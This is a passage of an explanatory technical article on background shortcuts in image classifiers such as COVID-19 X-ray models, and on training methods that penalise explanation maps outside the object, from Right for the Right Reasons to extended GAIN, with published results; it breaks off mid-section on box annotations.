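# Right for the right reasons regularisation and guided attention against background shortcuts in image models

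## Shortcuts in image backgrounds and how they are measured

Image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into classes, have a common fault in that they can score well by using the background of an image instead of its foreground. The foreground is the region that the task is about, such as a dog, a face or a pair of lungs, and the background is everything else. Right for the right reasons regularisation and guided attention are training methods meant to correct this fault. Both compute a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the network's answer during training, and penalise the network when the heatmap highlights areas outside the object.

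A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the common example of cows. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can label most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because the classification loss, the error score that training reduces, depends only on the label the network outputs, and detecting grass produces the right label nearly every time.

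### Chest X-rays from mixed hospitals

The best-documented case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Public collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays contained few or no healthy patients, so researchers took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and various websites, while its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, the sources used different styles of laterality marker, the small letter or token that shows which side of the patient is left or right.

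Their network did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted the markers, the image edges and the shoulders. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

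In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) shrank each X-ray until its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square of 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify the collection each image came from. For every pair of collections, the network still reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.93 and 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. If all COVID-19 images come from one collection, a "COVID-19 detector" can reach similar scores with most of the lungs hidden. They then trained the network to recognise COVID-19 in masked images and tested it against negatives from a collection left out of training. The AUC dropped to between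 0.36 and 0.68, roughly the level of guessing.

Tuberculosis datasets have the same problem, because the largest open collection of tuberculosis X-rays contains only patients with the disease. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, combined it with X-rays of healthy people from another source and trained DenseNet121, a convolutional network with 121 layers. They measured performance by macro F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed per class and averaged over classes. The network scored above 0.985 on held-out images from the training sources but 0.566 on images from elsewhere, which is close to random guessing between two classes.

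Taking all the images from one place removes the worst of this problem, but not all of it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network on PadChest, a large collection from a Spanish hospital, then tested it on X-rays with the lungs removed and on X-rays with everything but the lungs removed. For all five conditions, it did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. Some of the information it used outside the lungs may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can lie outside a tight lung outline, and performance recovered considerably when the researchers kept a rectangle around the lungs. Still, the result suggests that the network does not rely mainly on lung tissue.

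### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Developers normally shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. This catches a network that has memorised its training images but not one that relies on a shortcut, because shuffling preserves the link between shortcut and label in both parts. For example, a marker that identifies the hospital in the training images also identifies it in the test images.

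Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could do this by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. All three rules do well on a test set drawn at random from the same data, however large it is, so such a test can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

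An in-distribution test uses data from the same sources as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data from other sources, which for X-rays usually means other hospitals. A large gap between the two scores is a warning sign of shortcuts, but it needs careful interpretation.

The gap between a network's performance on its own hospital's images and on another's can have causes other than the background. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network architectures on each of four hospital collections and tested them on the other three. Networks trained on ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.92 on that collection and 0.48 to 0.54 on CheXpert, from Stanford. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier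 errors at a new hospital?*, also trained a DenseNet on ChestX-ray14, but its AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 on Stanford X-rays. The source of a training image did not reveal its label in either study. The studies covered somewhat different findings, and Rafferty and Rajan used labels for the Stanford images that software had extracted from written reports, whereas Chapagai and colleagues used the consensus of several radiologists. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but they hardly seem enough to account for an AUC of 0.82 in one study and one near 0.5, the level of chance, in the other.

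A poor macro F1 at a new hospital can also result from a badly placed decision threshold. Chapagai and colleagues found that their network still ranked Stanford patients well for oedema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUC above 0.82, but the share of cases it detected at its old threshold fell from 0.424 to 0.008. The threshold does not explain the tuberculosis example, where the ranking also failed, with an AUC of 0.576.

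A small gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance also doesn't rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as the hospitals they were trained on. If either attribute correlates with the disease in both places, the shortcut still works at the new hospitals and the out-of-distribution test misses it.

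### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers get a cleaner measurement by adding the shortcut themselves. Bassi and colleagues took photographs of three dog breeds and drew a shape in the background of each training image: a triangle for pugs, a circle for Tibetan mastiffs, a square for Pekingese. They then tested each network in three ways. The biased test keeps the shapes as they were in training. The standard test removes them. The deceiving test pairs each shape with the wrong breed. A network that ignores the background should score the same on all of them. An ordinary network without any guidance did this:

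| Test | Shape in the background | Macro F1 | Correct out of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Matches the breed | 0.926 | 192 |
| Standard | None | 0.419 | 89 |
| Deceiving | Belongs to another breed | 0.071 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 67 of the 201 images right. The network got 10 right, which means it followed the shape even when a different dog was clearly visible. The same network reached 0.556 on the standard test when trained on photographs without shapes, so training with the shapes had also kept the network from learning as much about dogs as it could have.

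Some experiments randomise the shortcut at test time instead of reversing it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) did this in *Right for the Right Reasons* with Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade encodes the digit during training but is random at test time. Randomising the shortcut is a milder test than reversing it, because the shade sometimes matches the digit by chance.

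A planted shortcut, such as a triangle beside a pug, is clearly defined and lies entirely in the background. Real shortcuts can be much messier, so passing these tests is better treated as a minimum requirement than as evidence that a method will work in a hospital.

### Explanation maps, masks and the guidance loss

An explanation map is a heatmap that shows how much each region of an image influenced a class score. Three kinds are common in this field.

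- The **input gradient** is the derivative of a model output with respect to each input pixel. A large value at a pixel means that a small change there would noticeably change the output. It has the full resolution of the image, but in deep networks it tends to be noisy.
- **Grad-CAM** uses one late layer of the network. Such a layer holds many feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient for the class in question and adds the grids together, which gives a blurry map of the regions that supported the class.
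- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through every layer to the pixels. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. The resulting map has positive values where the image raised the score and negative values where it lowered it.

A mask is an image-sized map with 1 on the foreground and 0 on the background. Guided training compares the explanation map with the mask and adds the result to the quantity that training minimises. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form, which in words is:

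total loss = classification loss + λ × disagreement between explanation map and mask

The second term, weighted by λ, is the guidance loss. A simple version adds up the strength of the explanation map wherever the mask is 0. At each training step, the program classifies a batch of images, computes their explanation maps, measures how much the maps disagree with the masks, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total loss. Relying on a corner marker now increases the network's loss even when its label is right.

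This procedure needs a map whose calculation can be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters, because training adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it would affect the disagreement. The three maps above meet this requirement. Methods that repeatedly alter parts of an image and measure how the output changes are a poor fit, and Ross and colleagues also considered them too slow to run on a whole dataset at every pass.

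Guidance also needs masks for the training images. Drawing them by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another model instead. Bassi and colleagues obtained their lung masks from an existing segmentation network (a network that outlines objects) and used another network to convert existing boxes around the dogs into outlines. A few images can lack masks, since training can skip the guidance term for them. After training, the classifier no longer needs the masks or maps and runs as fast as one trained without guidance.

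The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the network keeps using the shortcut, and if it is too large, the guidance term outweighs the classification task. Ross and colleagues advise a value that gives the two terms similar magnitudes. Bassi and colleagues multiply the classification loss by 1 − P and the guidance loss by P, where P is between 0 and 1. Developers would normally choose such a number by accuracy on held-out data, but using the shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy, so this method favours a weight that is too low. Dembinsky and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on images with a randomised shortcut. That works in an experiment, but a developer who does not know what the shortcut is has no such images.

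The approach also depends on the explanation being faithful. Ross and colleagues state that constraining the explanation should change the model's behaviour if the explanation faithfully describes that behaviour. A map can match the region a person marked (plausibility) without identifying what the output depends on (fidelity).

### The alternative: keeping the background out

The rival family of methods changes the architecture or the input instead of the loss. The most direct version uses one network to outline the lungs and erase everything else, and a second to classify what remains. This blocks a corner marker completely, but it requires running an extra network every time the system is used, and mistakes in the outline can harm classification. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that tight lung masks lowered macro F1 for both of the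 classifiers it tried, and that looser masks recovered only part of the drop. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because it discourages the use of a region without destroying it. Neither family can do much about a shortcut inside the foreground, and X-rays contain some. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained a network to identify which of four large collections an X-ray came from. It reached an F1 score of 99.28 per cent on images cropped to the lungs, and 98.96 per cent on images showing only the tissue of the heart and lungs.

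## Right for the right reasons: penalising input gradients outside the foreground

Ross and colleagues introduced the first of these training methods, known as RRR after the paper's title, in 2017. It uses the input gradient as its explanation map, and its guidance loss grows with the size of that gradient at every background pixel. Several later methods keep the structure of this loss but use a different explanation map.

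### The three terms of the loss

For a single training image, RRR minimises

total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × Σ g² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

Cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one.

The middle term is the guidance loss. In it, g is the derivative of the summed log-probabilities of all the classes with respect to one background pixel. The loss adds up g squared over background pixels only. Because g is squared, a pixel adds the same penalty whether brightening it would raise or lower the summed log-probabilities.

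The last term is weight decay, which sums the squares of all the network's parameters θ and so discourages large values. Ross and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001 and, in most experiments, λ₁ to 1,000.

When a network is 99 per cent sure of a class, changing a pixel hardly changes that probability, so its gradient is close to zero however much the network relies on the pixel. The log-probabilities of the unlikely classes still change, which is why the penalty uses logarithms. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best, and that summing over all classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone.

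They also considered asking for large gradients in the foreground instead of small ones in the background. They decided against it because a confident network can properly have small foreground gradients, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The guidance loss therefore does not prevent the foreground gradient from shrinking along with the background gradient.

### A gradient of a gradient

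Ordinary training runs the network forwards to get a loss, then backwards to find how each parameter affects that loss. RRR adds a backward pass from the log-probabilities to the pixels and computes the penalty from the resulting gradients. It then has to find how each parameter affects the penalty. Since the penalty is computed from derivatives, this last stage takes second derivatives, which measure how much a small change in a parameter alters the effect of a small change in a pixel on the log-probabilities.

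Penalising input gradients takes extra memory as well as time. A program can normally discard its intermediate results as it works backwards through the network. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025), which uses a similar gradient penalty to train image generators, notes that the program must keep the record of operations that produced the gradient so that it can differentiate through them again. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) found that training VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, was slower with RRR than without a penalty.

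Input gradient maps are quick to compute. On small digit images, Ross and colleagues computed one in 0.000045 seconds. LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output, took 1.54 seconds.

### The 2017 experiments

All the original experiments used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The first experiment used artificial five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore label every image correctly from the corners alone or from the three top-row pixels alone.

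Without guidance, the network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues penalised gradients at the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. The switch was gradual, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of the two rules. The switch required about 1,000 annotated images, or 5 per cent of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

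Guidance also changed how much data the network needed. When everything except the corners was penalised, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without guidance. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three different colours can be arranged in 24 ways, while four matching corners can be coloured in only four. A network that can't use an easy shortcut may need more examples to learn the intended task.

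The second experiment used Decoy MNIST, which adds a four-by-four-pixel grey square to one corner of each digit image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit. A network trained without the squares scored 96 per cent on ordinary test digits. When trained with them, it scored 99.6 per cent on its training images but only 55 per cent on test images whose squares had random shades. Penalising gradients inside the squares restored test accuracy to the level reached without them.

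A third experiment used tabular data instead of images. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Accuracy averaged 92 per cent over 350 random splits of the data, but fell to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After they penalised gradients on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test set included them.

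The text experiment was a weaker test because it had no planted shortcut for the penalty to correct. The network sorted posts from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, with 94 per cent accuracy. Input gradients and LIME mostly highlighted the same words. Some made sense, such as "church", and some did not, such as "edu" as a sign of atheism. The agreement between the two methods supports using input gradients to explain a small text classifier, but it provides little evidence about whether penalising them helps.

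### Finding another explanation without masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases where nobody has drawn masks or knows what the shortcut is. It trains a series of networks, each of which has to avoid the features that the earlier ones used:

1. Train a network with no guidance.
2. Compute its input gradients on all the training images, and mark every pixel whose gradient is at least 67 per cent as large as the largest in that image.
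3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked pixels.
4. Mark the pixels that this network relies on as well, and repeat until accuracy drops or the maps stop changing.

An expert then looks at the maps and picks the network that relies on the most sensible features. On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no useful rule left and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover ordinary accuracy, although the last network in the series sometimes began to use the grey squares again.

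This works best when the shortcut and the intended feature are separate and each is sufficient for the task. The procedure cannot tell which is which, so the result depends on the expert's choice at the end. If the first network had recognised digits by their shape, the second would have had to avoid the shape. On the discussion posts, test accuracy was unstable across repetitions.

### How the penalty can fall while the shortcut remains

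The guidance loss measures the absolute size of the background gradient, not its size relative to the foreground gradient, so a network can reduce the loss by becoming less sensitive to the whole image.

For example, suppose a model multiplies a foreground input by 1 and a background input by 2, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If both inputs are 1, the score is 3 and the probability is 0.953. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the background input is 2 × (1 − 2p), or −1.81. The penalty is the square of this derivative, 3.28.

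The intended solution is to stop using the background. A model with a foreground weight of 3 and a background weight of 0 gives the same probability for this input, and its penalty is zero.

Dividing both weights by ten also lowers the penalty. The score is now 0.3, the probability 0.574 and the gradient −0.030, so the penalty is about 0.0009, smaller by a factor of about 3,700. Yet the background input still counts twice as much as the foreground input. The division lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change the label it gives to any pair of inputs, because dividing a score by ten never changes its sign.

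The classification loss counteracts this, rising from 0.05 to 0.55 if the label is correct. But with λ₁ at 1,000, the weighted penalty falls from about 3,280 to 0.9, so the total loss can drop sharply while the model relies on the background as much as before.

Whether training causes a general loss of sensitivity depends on the network and the task. In the 2017 experiments, each pixel had its own weights in the first layer, so training could zero the weights for the corners of a digit image without affecting those for the middle. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so weakening a filter that detects a marker in the background also weakens it in the foreground. This makes a general loss of sensitivity more likely.

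In the extreme case, the penalty covers the whole image. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) shows that in linear regression, penalising the gradient at every input is equivalent to stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights without favouring any feature.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) provides evidence of the same thing in a real medical task. Ghitu and colleagues trained networks on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, and calculated how far the input gradient could vary when pixels changed slightly. RRR reduced this figure for the background from 0.42 to 0.0017, a factor of about 250, but the ratio of background to foreground fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network had become insensitive to both regions and learned poorly from either. Its average accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with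 82.0 per cent for a network without guidance.

### Why deep networks make it worse

Input gradients become noisier as networks get deeper. Many units in a typical network pass on positive values and block negative ones, and the gradient at a pixel depends on which units are passing values on. A tiny change to the image can switch some units on or off. Deeper networks have more units that can switch, so the gradient can jump between two images that look identical. Ghitu and colleagues report extreme jumps even in small convolutional networks without regularisation.

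RRR penalises the gradient only at the exact training images, so it achieves little if the gradient is small there but large a tiny step away. The background gradient also contains a lot of noise unrelated to the shortcut, which makes the penalty hard to reduce selectively.

Bassi and colleagues tested RRR on networks of 19 and 121 layers with images of 224 by 224 pixels, using the planted triangles, circles and squares. They tried λ₁ values as high as 10²⁰. Raising λ₁ lowered the penalty but did not necessarily make the network rely less on the shapes. Scores on the biased, standard and deceiving tests became equal only when λ₁ was so high that the network was practically guessing. RRR did reduce the reliance on the shapes. On the dog photographs, it raised macro F1 on the deceiving test from 0.071 without guidance to 0.299, still far below the 0.851 on the biased test.

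A large λ₁ can be reasonable, since squared gradients can be tiny and may need a large multiplier to have any effect. Ross and colleagues had found that the two losses could differ by a factor of ten without much harm. In the deep networks, however, no value of λ₁ both removed the shortcut and kept the network useful.

Tuberculosis detection went better, but Bassi and colleagues report that the best performance on X-rays from outside sources needed a λ₁ of 10⁸. With this setting, macro F1 on those X-rays rose from 0.566 to 0.663, while the score on the training sources fell from above 0.985 to 0.839. Some of that fall is expected when a network stops using a shortcut, but Bassi and colleagues suspect that the noisy gradients also reduced its general accuracy.

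Making the penalty relative would stop a network from lowering it by shrinking all its gradients, but would not reduce gradient noise. Bassi and colleagues applied a relative penalty to Gradient*Input, a map that multiplies each gradient by its pixel value. Training worked for a 19-layer network but did not converge for a 121-layer one.

### Influence functions

Other researchers kept the masks but changed the quantity they penalised. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) used influence functions, a statistical tool, to estimate how the network's parameters would have changed if a pixel in a training image had been slightly different. Input gradients measure only how the output of a fixed network would change with the image.

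The full calculation requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column for every parameter. Shao and colleagues replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which effectively leaves it out. They then multiplied the simplified influence by the input gradient and penalised the squared product in the background. The input gradient is still a factor, so dividing both weights by ten in the two-input model lowers this penalty too.

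On Decoy MNIST, the new penalty corrected the network in fewer passes through the data than RRR, although the whole run took nine minutes instead of seven. Shao and colleagues then trained VGG-16 on two more realistic tasks. One was to tell horses from dogs in photographs, where a source tag in the corner gave away many of the horses. The other was to detect a fungal infection in leaf tissue, where the network tended to look at the nutrient solution around the leaf. They scrambled one part of each test image and measured accuracy, in per cent, from what was left:

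| Task | Part left intact | No guidance | RRR | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or dog | Everything except the tag area | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horse or dog | Tag area only | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Leaf infection | Leaf | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaf infection | Background | 70 | 54 | 51 |

Influence functions did better on the leaves, where the network got more from the leaf and almost nothing from the background. The horse results are less convincing. The network guided by influence functions scored 76 per cent from the tag area alone, slightly more than the network without guidance, so it could evidently still use the tag. RRR reduced the tag-only score to 65 per cent. Shao and colleagues emphasise that their network did better without the tag than with only the tag, but the margin was wider with RRR.

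Using influence functions did not make the penalty weight easier to choose either. Shao and colleagues set it to ten million for the horse images and 0.0001 for the leaf images.

### Expected gradients

Erion and colleagues addressed a different weakness, called saturation. Suppose a network's output rises as a corner marker gets brighter and then levels off. When the marker is fully bright, the gradient there is zero, so RRR would not penalise the network for relying on the marker, even though removing it would change the answer.

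Their map, expected gradients, compares the image with other images from the training set. The program picks a random reference image and a random point on the way from the reference to the image being explained, as in a cross-fade between two photographs. It takes the gradient at that point and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images. The map is the average over many such draws:

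expected gradient at pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x is the image, x′ the reference, f the network's output and α a random number between 0 and 1. The values in the map add up to the output for this image minus the average output for the references. If a marker changes the output, its effect has to appear somewhere in the map, even if the gradient at the image itself is zero.

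An accurate average needs many reference draws, but Erion and colleagues found that one per image was enough during training, because the errors average out over many steps. That makes the method about as fast as RRR, with similar memory use. But *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that with 32 references, expected gradients took about 130 times as long as that paper's own method and used 3.5 times the memory.

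In their main image experiments, Erion and colleagues made the map smoother by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, without using masks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this more than doubled accuracy on test images with heavy added noise, while smoothing plain gradients did not have this effect. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent. When they allowed a loss of only one per cent, the gain in robustness was modest. These results show that expected gradients are a better map than plain gradients to train on for robustness to noise, but the experiments did not test whether a network stops using the background.

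### Contextual decomposition

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) penalised the contribution of a whole region at once. Contextual decomposition splits the values in each layer into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part that comes from everything else, and carries both forward to the output to give one score for the group. Training penalises the difference between this score and a target, which would be zero for the background. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) adds that the method can penalise interactions between features, which a separate gradient for each pixel does not isolate.

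The published comparisons are mixed. Erion and colleagues report that, in the results of Rieger and colleagues' paper, contextual decomposition did better than RRR and expected gradients on digits with a colour shortcut, but worse than both on digits with a grey decoy.

The two groups also disagreed about the methods' speed and memory use. Rieger and colleagues reported that expected gradients were too slow and used too much memory to run on the skin-lesion photographs. Erion and colleagues repeated the experiment while training all of VGG-16 and found that contextual decomposition was the slowest of the three methods and needed the most memory. They attribute the earlier result to Rieger and colleagues having trained only the final layers and computed the rest in advance.

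Both findings can be right because they describe different ways of training. Erion and colleagues accept that contextual decomposition is probably more efficient when it scores only a few groups of pixels and only part of the network needs training. A background mask meets the first condition because it defines a single group per image. But contextual decomposition needs separate rules for each type of layer, which makes it harder than a gradient to apply to new architectures.

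### Penalising gradients around each image

RRR was still in use as a baseline in 2025, when Ghitu and colleagues proposed R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), a version that deals directly with unstable gradients. R4 penalises the largest background gradient among all the images that one could make by slightly changing the background pixels. A network can no longer satisfy the penalty by having a small gradient at the training image and a large one at a nearly identical image.

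Finding the true maximum is impractical, so they tested three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step. Cert-R4 calculates a range that must contain every possible gradient and penalises the largest gradient that range allows. The first two can miss the worst case, and the third overestimates it.

The following results give accuracy in per cent, first averaged over groups of test images and then for the group with the lowest accuracy. A network that relies on a shortcut tends to do badly on groups where the shortcut is missing or misleading.

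| Dataset | No guidance | RRR | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 97.0 / 94.7 |
| Skin images with a planted decoy | 50.3 / 48.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 78.2 / 78.1 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 85.4 / 71.5 |
| Plants | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

RRR improved the worst-group score on every dataset, so it reduces reliance on shortcuts even where it lowers average accuracy. Cert-R4 improved on RRR in both worst-group score and average accuracy. Results on real photographs varied a good deal between runs. For RRR on the plant photographs, the standard deviation of the worst-group score was about 21 percentage points.

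Ghitu and colleagues also tried RRR with a smoothed gradient, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. On the skin lesions, smoothing raised average accuracy from 72.5 to 86.2 per cent, but worst-group accuracy only from 63.0 to 64.6 per cent. Noise in the gradient map therefore seems to explain much of the accuracy RRR lost on this dataset, but little of its remaining reliance on shortcuts.

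On Salient ImageNet, another of the study's real-world image datasets, Adv-R4 kept the 99.1 per cent accuracy of ordinary training, while RRR fell to 95.5 per cent. Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for this dataset. R4 also needed fewer masks than RRR. On Decoy MNIST, RRR got worse quickly as they removed masks from the training set, whereas Cert-R4 worked well with masks on a fifth of the images.

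## Guided attention: training on Grad-CAM maps with GAIN and extended GAIN

Bassi and colleagues note that Grad-CAM maps, unlike input gradients, are not very noisy even for large networks. In 2018, Li, Wu and colleagues made the Grad-CAM map part of training in *Tell Me Where to Look*, with a method they named the guided attention inference network (GAIN). "Attention" here means the regions that the map highlights, not the attention layers of transformers, networks that split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

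### From a class score to a Grad-CAM map

A late convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps F₁, F₂ and so on, each with Z cells. Let s be the network's score for one class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of s over the cells of that map:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂s/∂Fₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

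It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

A = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Fₖ)

The reason for these weights is easiest to see in a network such as DenseNet121, which averages each feature map into a single number and adds up those numbers with fixed weights vₖ. Apart from a constant, its class score is

s = (1/Z) × Σₖ Σᵢⱼ vₖ Fₖ(i, j)

The derivative of s with respect to any cell of feature map k is vₖ/Z, so wₖ equals vₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM value at a cell is therefore exactly the amount the cell adds to the score. In networks such as VGG, which have several more layers between the feature maps and the score, the gradient can differ from cell to cell and the average is only an approximation.

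The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network that Li and colleagues used, and the program stretches it to the size of the image. This assumes that each cell describes the part of the image at the same position, which the two formulas don't guarantee.

### Erasing what the map highlights

GAIN was not designed mainly to remove shortcuts. Li and colleagues wanted better maps for weakly supervised segmentation, which means learning to outline objects from labels that only list the objects in each image. A classifier's Grad-CAM map can serve as a first rough outline, but it usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. GAIN trains the network to produce a map of the whole object, in five steps:

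1. Classify the image I and compute a Grad-CAM map A for each class c in its label.
2. Convert the map into a soft mask, T(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−r(A − σ))), where σ is a threshold and r sets how sharp the threshold is.
3. Erase the highlighted region from the image: I* = I − T(A) ⊙ I, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.
4. Classify the erased image I* with the same network.
5. Penalise whatever score the class still receives.

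The penalty is the attention mining loss:

L_am = (1/n) × Σ s_c(I*), summed over the n classes in the label

If the map covers only a dog's face, the erased image still shows the body. The network still classifies it as a dog, so the loss is high. The loss falls as the map grows to cover everything that supports the class.

Step 2 uses a soft threshold because a hard threshold's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training could not adjust the map through it. With r = 10 and σ = 0.5, for example, a pixel with a map value of 0.8 gets 0.95 and is almost entirely erased, while a pixel with a value of 0.2 gets 0.05 and is barely changed.

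The basic version of GAIN adds this loss to the classification loss L_cl:

L_self = L_cl + α L_am

Li and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments. They state that training on both losses together prevents the map from covering, and so erasing, the entire image.

This version uses no masks, so it has no information about which part of the image is the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, the attention mining loss encourages a map that covers the water as well as the boat.

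### Adding masks

Extended GAIN adds an external supervision loss, which is the mean squared difference between the map and a mask H:

L_e = (1/n) × Σ (A − H)²

L_ext = L_cl + α L_am + λ L_e

Li and colleagues set λ to 10, and only 1 to 10 per cent of the training labels in their experiments were masks.

Unlike RRR, this loss cannot be satisfied by making the network less sensitive to the whole image. The target is 1 on the foreground, so shrinking the map everywhere moves it further from the mask there. The drawback is that the network must highlight the whole object, even if a small part is enough to identify the class.

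Guided attention improved segmentation. Li and colleagues trained GAIN on 10,582 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 kinds of object, and gave its maps to an existing segmentation method as rough outlines. They divided the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two covered, then averaged the result over classes. On the test set, the segmentation method scored 51.7 per cent with its usual outlines and 56.8 per cent with GAIN's. Extended GAIN raised the score to 59.6 per cent when trained with 200 masks and 62.1 per cent with 1,464.

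### Boats without water

Li and colleagues also tested whether guidance makes a classifier less dependent on the background. Most boats in PASCAL VOC are on water, and the maps of an ordinary network highlighted the water. They collected 50 photographs of boats with no water and 50 of water with no boats, then tested the networks they had already trained for segmentation. The following results give accuracy in per cent:

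| Test images | No guidance | GAIN | Extended, 9 boat masks | Extended, 23 boat masks | Extended, 78 boat masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC validation set | 83 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| Boats without water | 42 | 48 | 64 | 74 | 84 |
| Water without boats | 30 | 62 | 68 | 76 | 84 |
| Both new groups | 36 | 55 | 66 | 75 | 84 |

The unguided network predicted a boat in 70 per cent of the pictures of empty water. Training with GAIN but no masks corrected many of these errors but hardly improved the results for pictures of boats out of water. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat the boat and the water together as the object, so it no longer predicted a boat from water alone. Adding masks improved the results for both kinds of picture.

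The nine boat masks were part of a random set of 200 masks covering all the classes, and the versions with 23 and 78 boat masks used 400 and 1,464 masks in total. Masks of other objects may therefore have helped too. Each group had 50 photographs, so a single photograph changes the result by two percentage points, but a rise from 36 to 84 per cent is far too large to come from a few images classified correctly by chance.

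A second test used an industrial camera with a nearly symmetrical body, photographed in two orientations. Only small markers and gaps show which way it faces. Li and colleagues trained on 350 images of each orientation and drew boxes around the informative details in 20 of each. An ordinary network was close to 100 per cent accurate on new images with the same background and viewpoint, but close to 50 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the background and viewpoint changed. The guided network classified every image in both test sets correctly. This network was trained without the attention mining loss, so the improvement came from supervising the map directly.

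### Boxes instead of masks

A box takes only about a fifteenth of the time that a mask does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Attention Inference Network*, the journal version of the work, therefore added a loss for boxes:

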